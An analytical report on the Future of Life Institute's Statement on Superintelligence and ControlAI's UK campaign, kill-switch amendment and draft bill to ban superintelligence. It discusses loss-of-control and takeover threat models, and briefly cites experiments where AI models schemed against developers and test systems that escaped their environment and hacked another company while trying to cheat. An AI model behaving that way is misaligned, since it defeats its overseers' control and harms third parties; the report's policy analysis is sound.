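# FLI's Statement on Superintelligence and ControlAI's campaign to ban superintelligence

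## Background and FLI's Statement on Superintelligence

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies have said they intend to build it, and two non-profit organisations campaign to make building it illegal. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its thirty-word Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition, and invited the public to sign it. ControlAI works mainly through legislators. Its staff have briefed members of the UK Parliament individually, and in September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill they had drafted in the House of Commons.

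Both campaigns are motivated by a fear of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and FLI's president, explained the reasoning in Liron Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate of November 2025. He argued that machines that outperform people at every job would also outperform them at AI research, mining and building robot factories. The machines could then improve and multiply without human help, and people might have no further say in what happens on Earth. Tegmark claimed only that nothing guarantees a good outcome, not that a bad one is certain. The campaigns treat loss of control as the main way that advanced AI could cause the death of all humans, a possibility known as extinction risk. Dean Ball, Tegmark's opponent in the debate, did not rule out such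 dangers, but he had seen no persuasive account of how, mechanically, extinction would happen.

According to FLI's press release for the Statement, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the organisation dates from 2014 and has more than 35 full-time staff across the United States and Europe. Its co-founders include Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, its executive director. FLI publishes open letters, funds research fellowships and employs policy advocates. Andrea Miotti founded the London-based ControlAI in 2023.

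### Two texts from 2023

The Statement had two forerunners, and much of the debate about it concerns them. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. The signatories listed in *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments* include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on the subject, and Elon Musk. More than 33,700 people signed, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. None of the major companies paused. O'Brien (2025) recalled in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* that Musk was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

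Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the much less ambitious *Statement on AI Risk*. In a single sentence, it states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no policy, so signing it committed nobody to one, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed.

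Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, compared the three texts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He had declined to sign the pause letter but was at first glad it existed, a reaction he later came to see as a mistake. He wrote that critics had for years used the letter to attack anyone who warned about future AI, assuming they had all wanted a pause in 2023. He considered the 2025 Statement more prescriptive than the extinction sentence but less so than the pause letter, since it does not demand that anyone stop building ordinary AI now.

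### The text and its purpose

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would not be lifted until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". It does not specify a date, an enforcing body, or a threshold of computing power or capability at which the prohibition would apply.

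The statement's short preamble acknowledges the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring, but notes that many leading companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. It then lists the harms that could follow, including people becoming economically obsolete and losing power over their lives, losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, risks to national security, and possible human extinction. Because the list is so broad, someone who fears mass unemployment but thinks extinction far-fetched can sign the 2025 text in good conscience, whereas signing the 2023 sentence required accepting that extinction was a serious risk.

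FLI says it wants to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and well-known people oppose rushing to build superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when people know it, know that others know it, and know that the others know this too. An official who privately thinks the race is reckless may keep quiet for fear of being alone, and a long public list of names removes that reason for silence. The Center for AI Safety had described the purpose of its own one-sentence statement in nearly the same words, but its aim in 2023 was to make it known that experts took the most severe risks seriously, while FLI's in 2025 was to make it known that they opposed rushing to build superintelligence. Tegmark was blunter on launch day, when he told O'Brien that he wanted to stigmatise the race until the US government stepped in.

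FLI's website now dates Hardin's press release 27 March 2026. That cannot be the statement's launch date, because O'Brien's report for the Associated Press and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) both appeared on 22 October 2025.

### Who signed

FLI had evidently worked to get signatories from across the political spectrum. The best-known scientists who signed are Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and later won a Nobel Prize. Five Nobel laureates had signed at the start and eight by the end of the month, including the economist Daron Acemoğlu and the physicist Frank Wilczek. Signatories from national security included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and several British and European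 parliamentarians also signed.

The religious signatories include Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Signatories from business include Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson, and those from the arts include Stephen Fry, Kate Bush and will.i.am. Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, also signed and drew most of the headlines. The conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck were surprising signatories. O'Brien saw their signatures as an attempt by FLI to reach Donald Trump's movement while the White House was working to loosen limits on AI.

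Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, but the people who run those companies did not. Tegmark had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign. He said he sympathized with them because each was under pressure not to let a rival get ahead. Their absence is a real loss compared with 2023, when the same executives signed a sentence about extinction. It is also unsurprising, because the new statement asks the government to forbid their stated goal.

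The number of signatories is hard to establish because FLI's published totals disagree. They appear in two newsletters, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* and *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), on FLI's open letters page, and on the Statement's own site.

| Date | Signatures | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | over 15,000 | FLI's launch-day post, in its October newsletter |
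| By 27 October 2025 | 32,214 | Mowshowitz |
| End of October 2025 | almost 65,000 | FLI's October newsletter |
| About the end of November 2025 | over 120,000 | FLI's November newsletter |
| June 2026 | 134,015 | FLI's list of open letters |
| July 2026 | 71,390 | The Statement's own site |

The rise to 120,000 took, in FLI's words, "just over one month", which puts it near the end of November 2025 rather than the middle. The last two rows differ by 62,625, which may be partly explained by a second version of the petition on the campaigning platform Ekō. The Statement's site credits 5,000 of its 71,390 signatures to Ekō. On launch day, the forum user plex (2025) guessed in *Statement on Superintelligence* that Ekō checked signatures less strictly and that FLI added them to its total. The figures would diverge if FLI later stopped counting most of the Ekō signatures on one page but not the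 other, or if it removed signatures that failed its checks, which include email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. Both explanations are conjecture. The list of open letters also dates the Statement to 22 September 2025, a month too early, so its total may be unreliable and about 70,000 is the more cautious figure.

### What the poll asked

Alongside the Statement, FLI released a poll relevant to the condition of public buy-in. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

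Respondents first read a description of "Superhuman AI", which the firm defined as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The definition is close to the Statement's. The description gave examples such as inventing new technologies and outmanoeuvring human organisations in strategic planning. Respondents also read that many researchers expected AI to go from expert-level to superhuman in perhaps months or even weeks, and that proponents saw enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

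Bryson Gillette then asked how such AI should be developed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said nobody should ever develop it, and 34% said development should wait for confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. FLI's 64% figure combines these two groups. Bryson Gillette classed another 16% as ambiguous and 16% as "bought in", because they wanted development either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) puts the share choosing "as quickly as possible" at 5%.

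The 73% who supported "slow, heavily regulated" development were answering another question, in which respondents rated several approaches to AI development one at a time. On that question, 12% opposed strong regulation and 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The 64% figure for superhuman AI comes from a separate question. Respondents could support as many approaches as they liked, so the percentages add up to far more than 100.

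In the press release and the debate with Ball, Tegmark summed up the poll by saying that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He appears to have subtracted the 5% from 100%. If so, his 95% includes the 16% whom the pollsters found ambiguous, the few who fall in no category, and roughly 11% who were content to leave superhuman AI to normal business processes. That last group is hard to count as opponents of a race, because companies normally compete, and FLI objects to that competition.

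The 5% also depends on how the question was asked. When respondents rated "unrestricted development" on its own, 52% of those who work in AI or machine learning supported it, as did 39% of those who scored lowest on a test of what current AI can do. These low scorers made up 15% of the sample, so the supporters among them alone were about 6% of all respondents, more than FLI's 5%. Many people will support an approach presented on its own but not choose it over the alternatives. The poll does support the conclusion that nearly two thirds of Americans, after reading a short description, would either never build superhuman AI or require its builders to confirm its safety first. That share was 72% among the respondents who knew most about current AI and 49% among those who knew least, so ignorance of the technology does not explain it. Still, 67% of respondents thought that someone would develop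 superhuman AI, and only 23% thought that something would prevent it.

### The dispute over so short a call

Ball had helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before joining the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He called the Statement counterproductive and silly. His argument, as Mowshowitz relates it, is that without worldwide coordination somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, even if one country forbids it. Coordination strong enough to stop everybody would require a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, which would be worse. On this view, the thirty-word Statement is pleasant to sign because it leaves out these problems. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed the argument and described the text as a "Stop AI" letter.

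In the debate that Shapira hosted, Ball argued that a ban would require a legal definition of superintelligence. He described a system that has largely solved mathematics, outdoes every lawyer and programmer, and speeds up AI research itself. He expected something like this by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous, but said many plausible definitions would outlaw it. He also argued that lifting the ban would require evidence that superintelligence is safe, which researchers cannot get by speculation alone. They would have to build at least large parts of it and test them in confinement. Under a ban, he said, only a specially licensed group could do this, and that group would hold a monopoly, perhaps a global one controlled by governments.

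Ball objects most to the clause "until proven safe", which FLI probably meant as a concession. He wrote that he would have kept silent if the statement had said that superintelligence should never be built. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, because he had assumed the clause was there to win over people like Ball.

Mowshowitz replied that Ball and Krishnan offered only two options, a race or a world authority, and that people who object to the race need not accept the authority. He argued that opponents of the race could make it known that a great many people oppose building superintelligence under present conditions before looking for ways to prevent it. He also thought the critics' own forecasts weakened their case. Krishnan did not expect even human-level AI soon, and if he was right, a reasonable version of the prohibition would hardly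 affect AI development for years. Scott Alexander, another widely read blogger, defended statements of intent that come without a plan, arguing that specific plans can follow once people know that others care. He also asked why even Ball's imagined version of the policy would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, saying that people rightly called for a ban before anyone had settled the legal meaning of "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

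This seems a sufficient defence of publishing the Statement, since a text meant to show how many people hold a view does not need an enforcement clause. But the replies mostly do not answer Ball's point about testing. If scientists can agree that superintelligence is safe only after experimenting with something close to it, somebody must be allowed to run those experiments. The supporters also disagree about what would count as success. One maintained that developers can prove safety before they build. Mowshowitz, another supporter, doubted that anyone could ever prove it and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

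In a comment that Hardin printed with the press release, Russell replied that the Statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say has a significant chance of causing human extinction. Tegmark argued similarly against Ball that a law need not define superintelligence. It can name the outcomes that society will not accept, such as the overthrow of the government, and require companies to satisfy independent experts that their systems will not cause them. Drug makers already work this way, and the builder of a nuclear reactor must calculate before construction starts that a meltdown would happen less than once in ten thousand years.

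Ball observed that this was now a licensing regime, not a ban, and he disliked it for other reasons. He thought a regulator of such a general technology would need very broad powers, and industries threatened by AI would use those powers to block it. He conceded that lawsuits after the fact are no remedy for a catastrophe whose damage exceeds any company's assets.

The licensing reading makes the Statement more practical, and it fits the safety condition well, since no drug is legal to sell until its maker has shown that it works and is safe enough. It fits the public buy-in condition badly, because regulators do not poll the public before they approve a medicine, and in Tegmark's scheme the experts decide. Not all the signatories want a licence to be available, either. Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari called it completely unnecessary.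 But Bengio, who signed the same thirty-word Statement, wrote about what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence".

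## ControlAI's campaign among UK parliamentarians

FLI published its statement and invited anyone to sign, while ControlAI took a different text to legislators one at a time. ControlAI's strategy, set out in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, has two steps. Campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then inform everyone involved in the democratic process, including legislators, ministers, civil servants and journalists, and ask each to take a position.

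The policies go well beyond the text that UK lawmakers signed. They include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, prohibitions on dangerous capabilities such as hacking and automated AI research, and a licensing system for advanced AI. Before running a system, companies would also have to demonstrate that it will not use forbidden capabilities. ControlAI hopes that individual countries will pass such laws first and then agree to enforce them internationally.

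ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* argues that rival plans leave the hardest part to someone else. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, can report a danger, but nothing then obliges the company to stop. ControlAI also objects to placing trusted people in AI companies and governments, a strategy it attributes to the funder Open Philanthropy, because the public has no say in it and there are few such posts to fill. It believes open persuasion avoids both faults, and anyone can join in. ControlAI's plan also has a gap, because a backbencher who is fully persuaded by a briefing still cannot make a government legislate.

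### How the briefings work

ControlAI's staff first write to parliamentarians, then brief those who agree to meet, ask them to sign a statement, encourage them to speak publicly, and help them with parliamentary questions, debates and amendments.

Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, described the early meetings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). She first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, found this slow, and turned to cold outreach. She followed up persistently and tried to end each meeting by asking which colleague might be interested. She estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot. Few had staff with time to research it, and many welcomed having 45 minutes to ask basic questions.

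García Martínez found that a campaigner who simply asserts that AI could cause extinction is likely to be disbelieved. She instead hands over the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk with its list of signatories, and lets the parliamentarian find the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them. Then she explains what worries the signatories. A neural network acquires its abilities by learning from large amounts of data, not through developers programming them line by line, and nobody fully understands the result. She cites experiments in which AI models schemed against their developers, and a speech in which Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

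Like Tegmark, she argues that AI should meet the safety standards of other high-risk industries, such as bridges and aircraft. She also cites a poll ControlAI ran with YouGov, in which 87% supported requiring AI developers to prove their systems safe before release. Some parliamentarians suspect that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. She answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to do the same. Other doubts are harder to anticipate. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and one parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project it considered too dangerous.

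By February 2026 García Martínez had held more than 150 meetings, 140 of them first briefings. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she reports that party mattered less than she had expected, and less than a background in computer science or experience with problems that need coordination, such as environmental ones. One parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what they could do about the threat, and she has since brought up practical next steps earlier.

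When she first showed the statement to MPs and their staff, they told her that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". More than 100 people later signed it, and she now wants far more evidence before giving up a point of principle. Her accounts are a campaigner's own, but she allows for the fact that parliamentarians are generally too polite to call a meeting a waste of time. She ignores compliments and looks for signatures, introductions and offers to sponsor events.

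### What the parliamentarians signed

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* first says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing extinction risk a global priority. It then contrasts specialised AI, which helps science, medicine and public services, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it urges the UK to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It does not mention a prohibition, a moratorium or a pause.

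ControlAI often describes the signatories as recognising extinction risk, but the first part of the statement only reports what other people have said. Signatories make the claim about security in their own voice and without qualification. The request for regulation is modest, at least for Labour MPs, because their party had already promised it. Labour's 2024 manifesto committed to binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, as a House of Lords Library briefing explains. The government repeatedly delayed them. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said she was thinking about specific areas rather than "a big all-encompassing bill".

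García Martínez presents the current wording as the one her team has used since September 2024, and no earlier version with different wording is known. ControlAI's summaries from early 2025 mention extinction risk and regulation but not national security, perhaps only because they were short.

ControlAI itself wanted a ban. When the number of supporters passed 100, Andrea Miotti said that countries should prohibit superintelligence and restrict its precursors (Friedman, 2025, *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*). García Martínez says her team began to argue more directly for a prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the problem. Some MPs called for a ban in debates and articles in December 2025, and a former defence secretary argued for one in a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank.

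Other supporters have different priorities. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer and signatory, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success for her would be serious investment in British AI and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, "with guardrails put in place". A signature alone therefore doesn't show that someone supports a ban.

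### The count and the conversion rate

ControlAI gives inconsistent start dates for the campaign. García Martínez writes that briefings began in September 2024 and became systematic in November, and ControlAI's page on its UK work also gives November. A summary of results by Miotti (2026) starts in December. The differences may reflect a pilot followed by a full launch, but they affect any claim about the campaign's speed. Signing up 125 people works out to nearly eight a month over 16 months, or just above six a month over 20.

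ControlAI's *Our Campaign* lists 24 supporters, a count from early 2025. The total passed 100 in the second week of December 2025 and had passed 110 by January 2026. A comparison of political campaigns that lgonza co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum gives 125 on 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. In late July, Ahmed still gave the total as "more than 125".

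García Martínez says the campaign grew slowly until it had about ten supporters, steadily until it had 40 or 50, and then faster, as supporters introduced their colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted taking part. She wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading faster and faster. That may be true of speeches and questions, but new signatures slowed from about eight a month between early 2025 and December to about five a month from then until May. Staff may have moved on to debates and amendments, or the people easiest to persuade may already have signed.

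In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she met had signed. lgonza later reported a rate of 48.5%, counting only people who did not support the campaign before a meeting. If both rates count from the start of the campaign, about 23 of the first 70 people signed and about 78 of the first 160, so the later meetings succeeded roughly 60% of the time. Practice and a longer list of supporters would both help, as would introductions, because someone introduced by a friendly colleague is easier to persuade than a stranger. Neither rate estimates how a typical parliamentarian would respond, since both leave out everyone who ignored the invitation.

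Briefings also cannot account for all 125 signatures. At a conversion rate of 48.5%, 160 meetings would produce about 78, leaving 47. UK subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, but lgonza credits these with only five to ten signatures, which leaves around 40. The conversion rate excludes people who signed by email without a meeting, or in person before their meeting began, but nobody has published a breakdown. The remainder could be larger if the 160 meetings include follow-ups or meetings with staff alone, as García Martínez's total of 150 did.

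### How fast was it?

The comparison by lgonza and a co-author covers ControlAI and eight other UK campaigns, which they chose for variety in method, size and political context. They conclude that ControlAI is among the fastest and most resource-efficient campaigns they found and deserves more funding. They disclose that they are members of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. They also disclose that ControlAI supplied some of the data and had the chance to comment on their draft.

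Two of the eight are of little use for judging parliamentary recruitment, because Greenpeace collected pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors. The authors' figures give the following monthly rates for the other six.

| Campaign | Parliamentarians | Time | Per month | Staff on parliamentary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 10–20 |
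| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 | about 3 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 3.7 | 1–2 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | 3 years | 1.4 | 0.5–2 |
| Results UK (anti-poverty) | over 375 | 40 years | 0.8 | 6–8 |
| Conservative Environment Network | over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 | 3–5 |

ControlAI ranks near the top partly because it counts 32 supporters in the devolved legislatures, who cannot vote on bills at Westminster. Without them, its rate falls to 5.8 supporters a month, below that of the People's Pledge, which counted only MPs. ControlAI had only about 46 MPs after 16 months, while the People's Pledge had 87 after 12. ControlAI does better per staff member, with about 31 signatures a year, compared with 17 to 29 for the People's Pledge and 22 to 45 for Zero Hour. That puts it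 among the most efficient campaigns, but not clearly first.

The best argument for ControlAI is that it started with so little. It had no contacts in Parliament, and before it began, the only sitting legislator anywhere known to have signed a statement on AI extinction risk was the US congressman Ted Lieu. By contrast, when the People's Pledge started, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. ControlAI's support also differs in kind from that of the Big Ask, whose 412 MPs had signed an early day motion. A politician gives up almost nothing by signing one, whereas the authors rate ControlAI's request as demanding. That rating seems right for the word "extinction" but generous for the demand for regulation, which was already nominally government policy.

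The comparison shows that three people can quickly recruit parliamentarians to an unfamiliar cause, but it cannot show that recruitment changes policy, because it measures only signatures. The Big Ask had a climate bill in the Queen's Speech 18 months after its launch and an Act of Parliament within three and a half years. After 16 months, ControlAI had two debates and an amendment that the Commons had not yet considered.

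The authors also counted 530 documented meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the technology department, the figures were 314 and none. They warn that the figures are not directly comparable, because companies concentrate on ministers and ControlAI on backbenchers, and that a meeting does not prove undue influence. The comparison still shows the main weakness of ControlAI's position, which is that UK governments write most of the laws that pass and the campaign had recruited mostly people outside government.

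### Two debates in the House of Lords

ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says the organisation sparked two Lords debates in January 2026. Both peers who opened them thanked ControlAI for its support, but ControlAI was not the only cause. On 8 January Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, started from a warning by the head of MI5 about AI systems that may evade human control. He had also spoken about the subject two years earlier, before the campaign began.

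According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Fairfax asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens extinction, to prevent its development in the UK, and to champion an international agreement to prohibit it. Nine of the 12 peers who spoke, excluding ministers, appear on ControlAI's list of supporters, though some may have signed later. Their arguments varied. Baroness Kidron worried more about dependence on American companies, and Lord Clement-Jones asked for binding legislation. Lord Goldsmith said that numerous parliamentarians, many of them in the room, had called for a prohibition until people know how to control superintelligence. If he was referring to the campaign statement, he overstated it.

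Lord Leong, replying for the government, said existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. He pointed to the AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested more than 30 advanced models, and to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable. Clement-Jones asked whether this approach gave developers of general-purpose AI a free pass. Leong said the government was still working out at which level to regulate, and that he personally thought a single AI bill would be very difficult. He did not take up any of Fairfax's three requests.

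On 29 January Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and signatory, asked about an international moratorium. He argued that countries had agreed nuclear and chemical weapons treaties in equally turbulent times, and noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. The objections recorded in Hansard (2026) were mostly about feasibility. Baroness Neville-Jones called a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not cooperate under Donald Trump. Lord Tarassenko thought it unenforceable. He backed Baroness Harding's proposal for an ethics commission and asked for a consultation on whether to force companies to submit their models for safety testing. Lord Strasburger called a moratorium the only hope, though he conceded that it would be hard to agree and harder to enforce.

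Baroness Lloyd did not mention a moratorium in her reply (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). She said that nobody could be sure how AI would develop, declined to speculate about legislation, and argued that Britain would be safest if it led the world in developing and deploying AI. Hersey (2026) treated this as a dismissal in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*. Lloyd's argument contradicts the campaign's, since ControlAI regards competition to build more capable AI as the source of the danger. Five days later Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive. Leong replied that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Hansard, 2026). By then ministers were discussing the subject regularly but had not changed their policy.

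### Amendment NC12

On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a signatory, tabled new clause 12 (NC12) to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He had drafted it with ControlAI's help. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 co-sponsors: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. At least eight had signed the campaign statement.

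The clause would have allowed regulations giving the secretary of state "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems it runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important computer network, and that it posed a catastrophic risk, which could mean large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises, and could ask the High Court for relief if the government stepped in to enforce the rules.

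This was an emergency brake and would not have stopped anyone from developing superintelligence. It applied only to AI that was already available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services, so a dangerous model that a company was still testing internally would not have triggered it.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* overstates what the clause does when it says that the clause defines superintelligence, possibly for the first time in law. The clause gives superintelligence as an example of a dangerous system but does not say what it is. It requires the government to report every six months on possible causes of an AI emergency, including the development of AI that could act on its own to endanger the country, escape human control and destabilise international relations. It counts so-called superintelligent AI among such systems.

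The Commons reached the clause on 16 June and considered it in a large group with other proposals, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records three votes that day, including one that defeated a proposed digital sovereignty strategy by 255 to 77. NC12 evidently did not make it into the bill, since peers were still asking the government to introduce emergency shutdown powers in early September, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government tabled its own AI amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent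 them from recurring.

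## ControlAI's bill to prohibit superintelligence and the response to it

The campaign statement asked for binding regulation, and amendment NC12 would have given ministers an emergency off switch, but neither would have made it illegal to build superintelligence. Alex Sobel was already calling for a ban in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). He wanted Labour's promised AI bill to outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence and create a regulatory regime to enforce the ban. He presented this as a way for Labour to keep its promise, although Labour had promised only to regulate.

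The promised bill did not appear, and ControlAI wrote one itself with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement.

In July 2026, Sobel announced in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that he would introduce a bill. As a new argument, he cited OpenAI's admission that AI systems it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, while looking for ways to cheat. He still wanted a kill switch but thought it had limits, because a superintelligent system would be more capable than the engineers and security services trying to stop it. He also quoted Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientific officer of the AI Security Institute, who thought the best plan was not to build superintelligent AI yet. Irving's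 "yet" leaves room to build it later, whereas ControlAI's bill has no end date and, unlike FLI's Statement, no conditions for lifting the ban.

### What the bill would forbid

The May 2026 draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has 42 clauses. The version introduced in September appears to be nearly the same. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report on the introduced bill by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes a definition that differs from the draft's only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". It also describes the same kinds of precursor controls, offences and treaty duty. The account below follows the draft, and details such as the size of the fines may have changed.

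The draft defines a superintelligent system by its power rather than its intelligence, as one that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. It is unclear whether a system must be able to do this to all four or only to one. A model that had solved most of mathematics would fall outside the definition unless it also had this power, which partly answers Dean Ball's complaint that a legal definition would outlaw harmless systems. But nobody can safely test whether an AI system could defeat a government, and a prosecution after it had done so would come too late. In practice the bill would therefore depend on its rules about precursors, which are the resources, skills and research aims that it treats as steps towards superintelligence.

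The draft bill would require the home secretary to list compute, meaning the capacity of chips designed mainly for AI work, as a precursor resource. It sets no limit on compute. Suppliers designated by the home secretary, with priority for the biggest, would record who their customers are, how much capacity each receives and, as far as they know, what it is for. Any supplier that suspected a customer of using its chips to commit an offence would have to report it.

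The draft lists four precursor skills: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the AI system can use it without a person meaningfully directing the important steps. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against materially improving these skills, such as filtering training data and making sure that training does not reward their use. They would also have to watch for other abilities that carry over into these skills, as programming can into hacking.

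The strictest rules concern automated AI research, which the draft calls an "accelerant". Pursuing it intentionally would be a crime with the same penalties as developing superintelligence. The term covers attempts to have AI systems carry out a substantial part of AI research, from choosing hypotheses to designing chips, with "material autonomy". A system has this autonomy if it determines or materially influences the research's aims, designs or methods, and no person specified or approved them before each important stage.

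ControlAI's bill would make it an offence to develop superintelligence, or facilitate its development, intentionally or recklessly. Someone charged with doing so intentionally could not plead that the work was meant to bring benefits, followed a voluntary safety code, or was a by-product of other research. Deploying or operating a superintelligent system would be a separate offence. The rules would also bind the Crown, and the draft makes no exception for safety testing. Because the bill licenses nobody, it avoids the licensed monopoly that Ball had predicted, but it would also stop anyone in Britain from running the safety experiments he thinks necessary.

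Individuals could go to prison for life. Employees who took part in a company's offence would also be liable, unless they could show that they did not intend it, could not reasonably have known about it and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Inspectors could enter a company's premises and test its models without the company watching. If a precursor skill approached a dangerous level, the home secretary could order a developer to stop work for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rules. The May draft also contains errors that would matter in a criminal law. For instance, it attaches the fine for ignoring the precautions to a subsection that creates no offence.

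The home secretary would have to seek an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, with inspections and measures to induce other states to join. The draft requires a ministerial meeting with other countries at least every six months and an annual report to Parliament. The home secretary's duty is only to seek an agreement, since no British law can make other governments agree. The offences apply only to activities in the UK. A company that built superintelligence entirely abroad would commit no crime under the bill until it deployed or operated the system in Britain. The bill would probably cover Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, even when it used computers overseas, because the draft treats an activity as British if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps takes place in the UK.

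### A worked example

Suppose that a British company with a worldwide turnover of £10 billion trains a new model that is materially better at hacking autonomously. If the company intended this, prosecutors could charge it with an intentional offence, because under the draft, work designed to improve a precursor skill counts as work designed to facilitate superintelligence. If the company instead wanted a model that was better at programming, and the hacking ability came with it, prosecutors would have to show that the company was reckless.

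They would first need to show a substantial risk that the company's work could develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. The court would presume this risk because the work improved the model's hacking ability. The draft does not specify whether the company may rebut the presumption.

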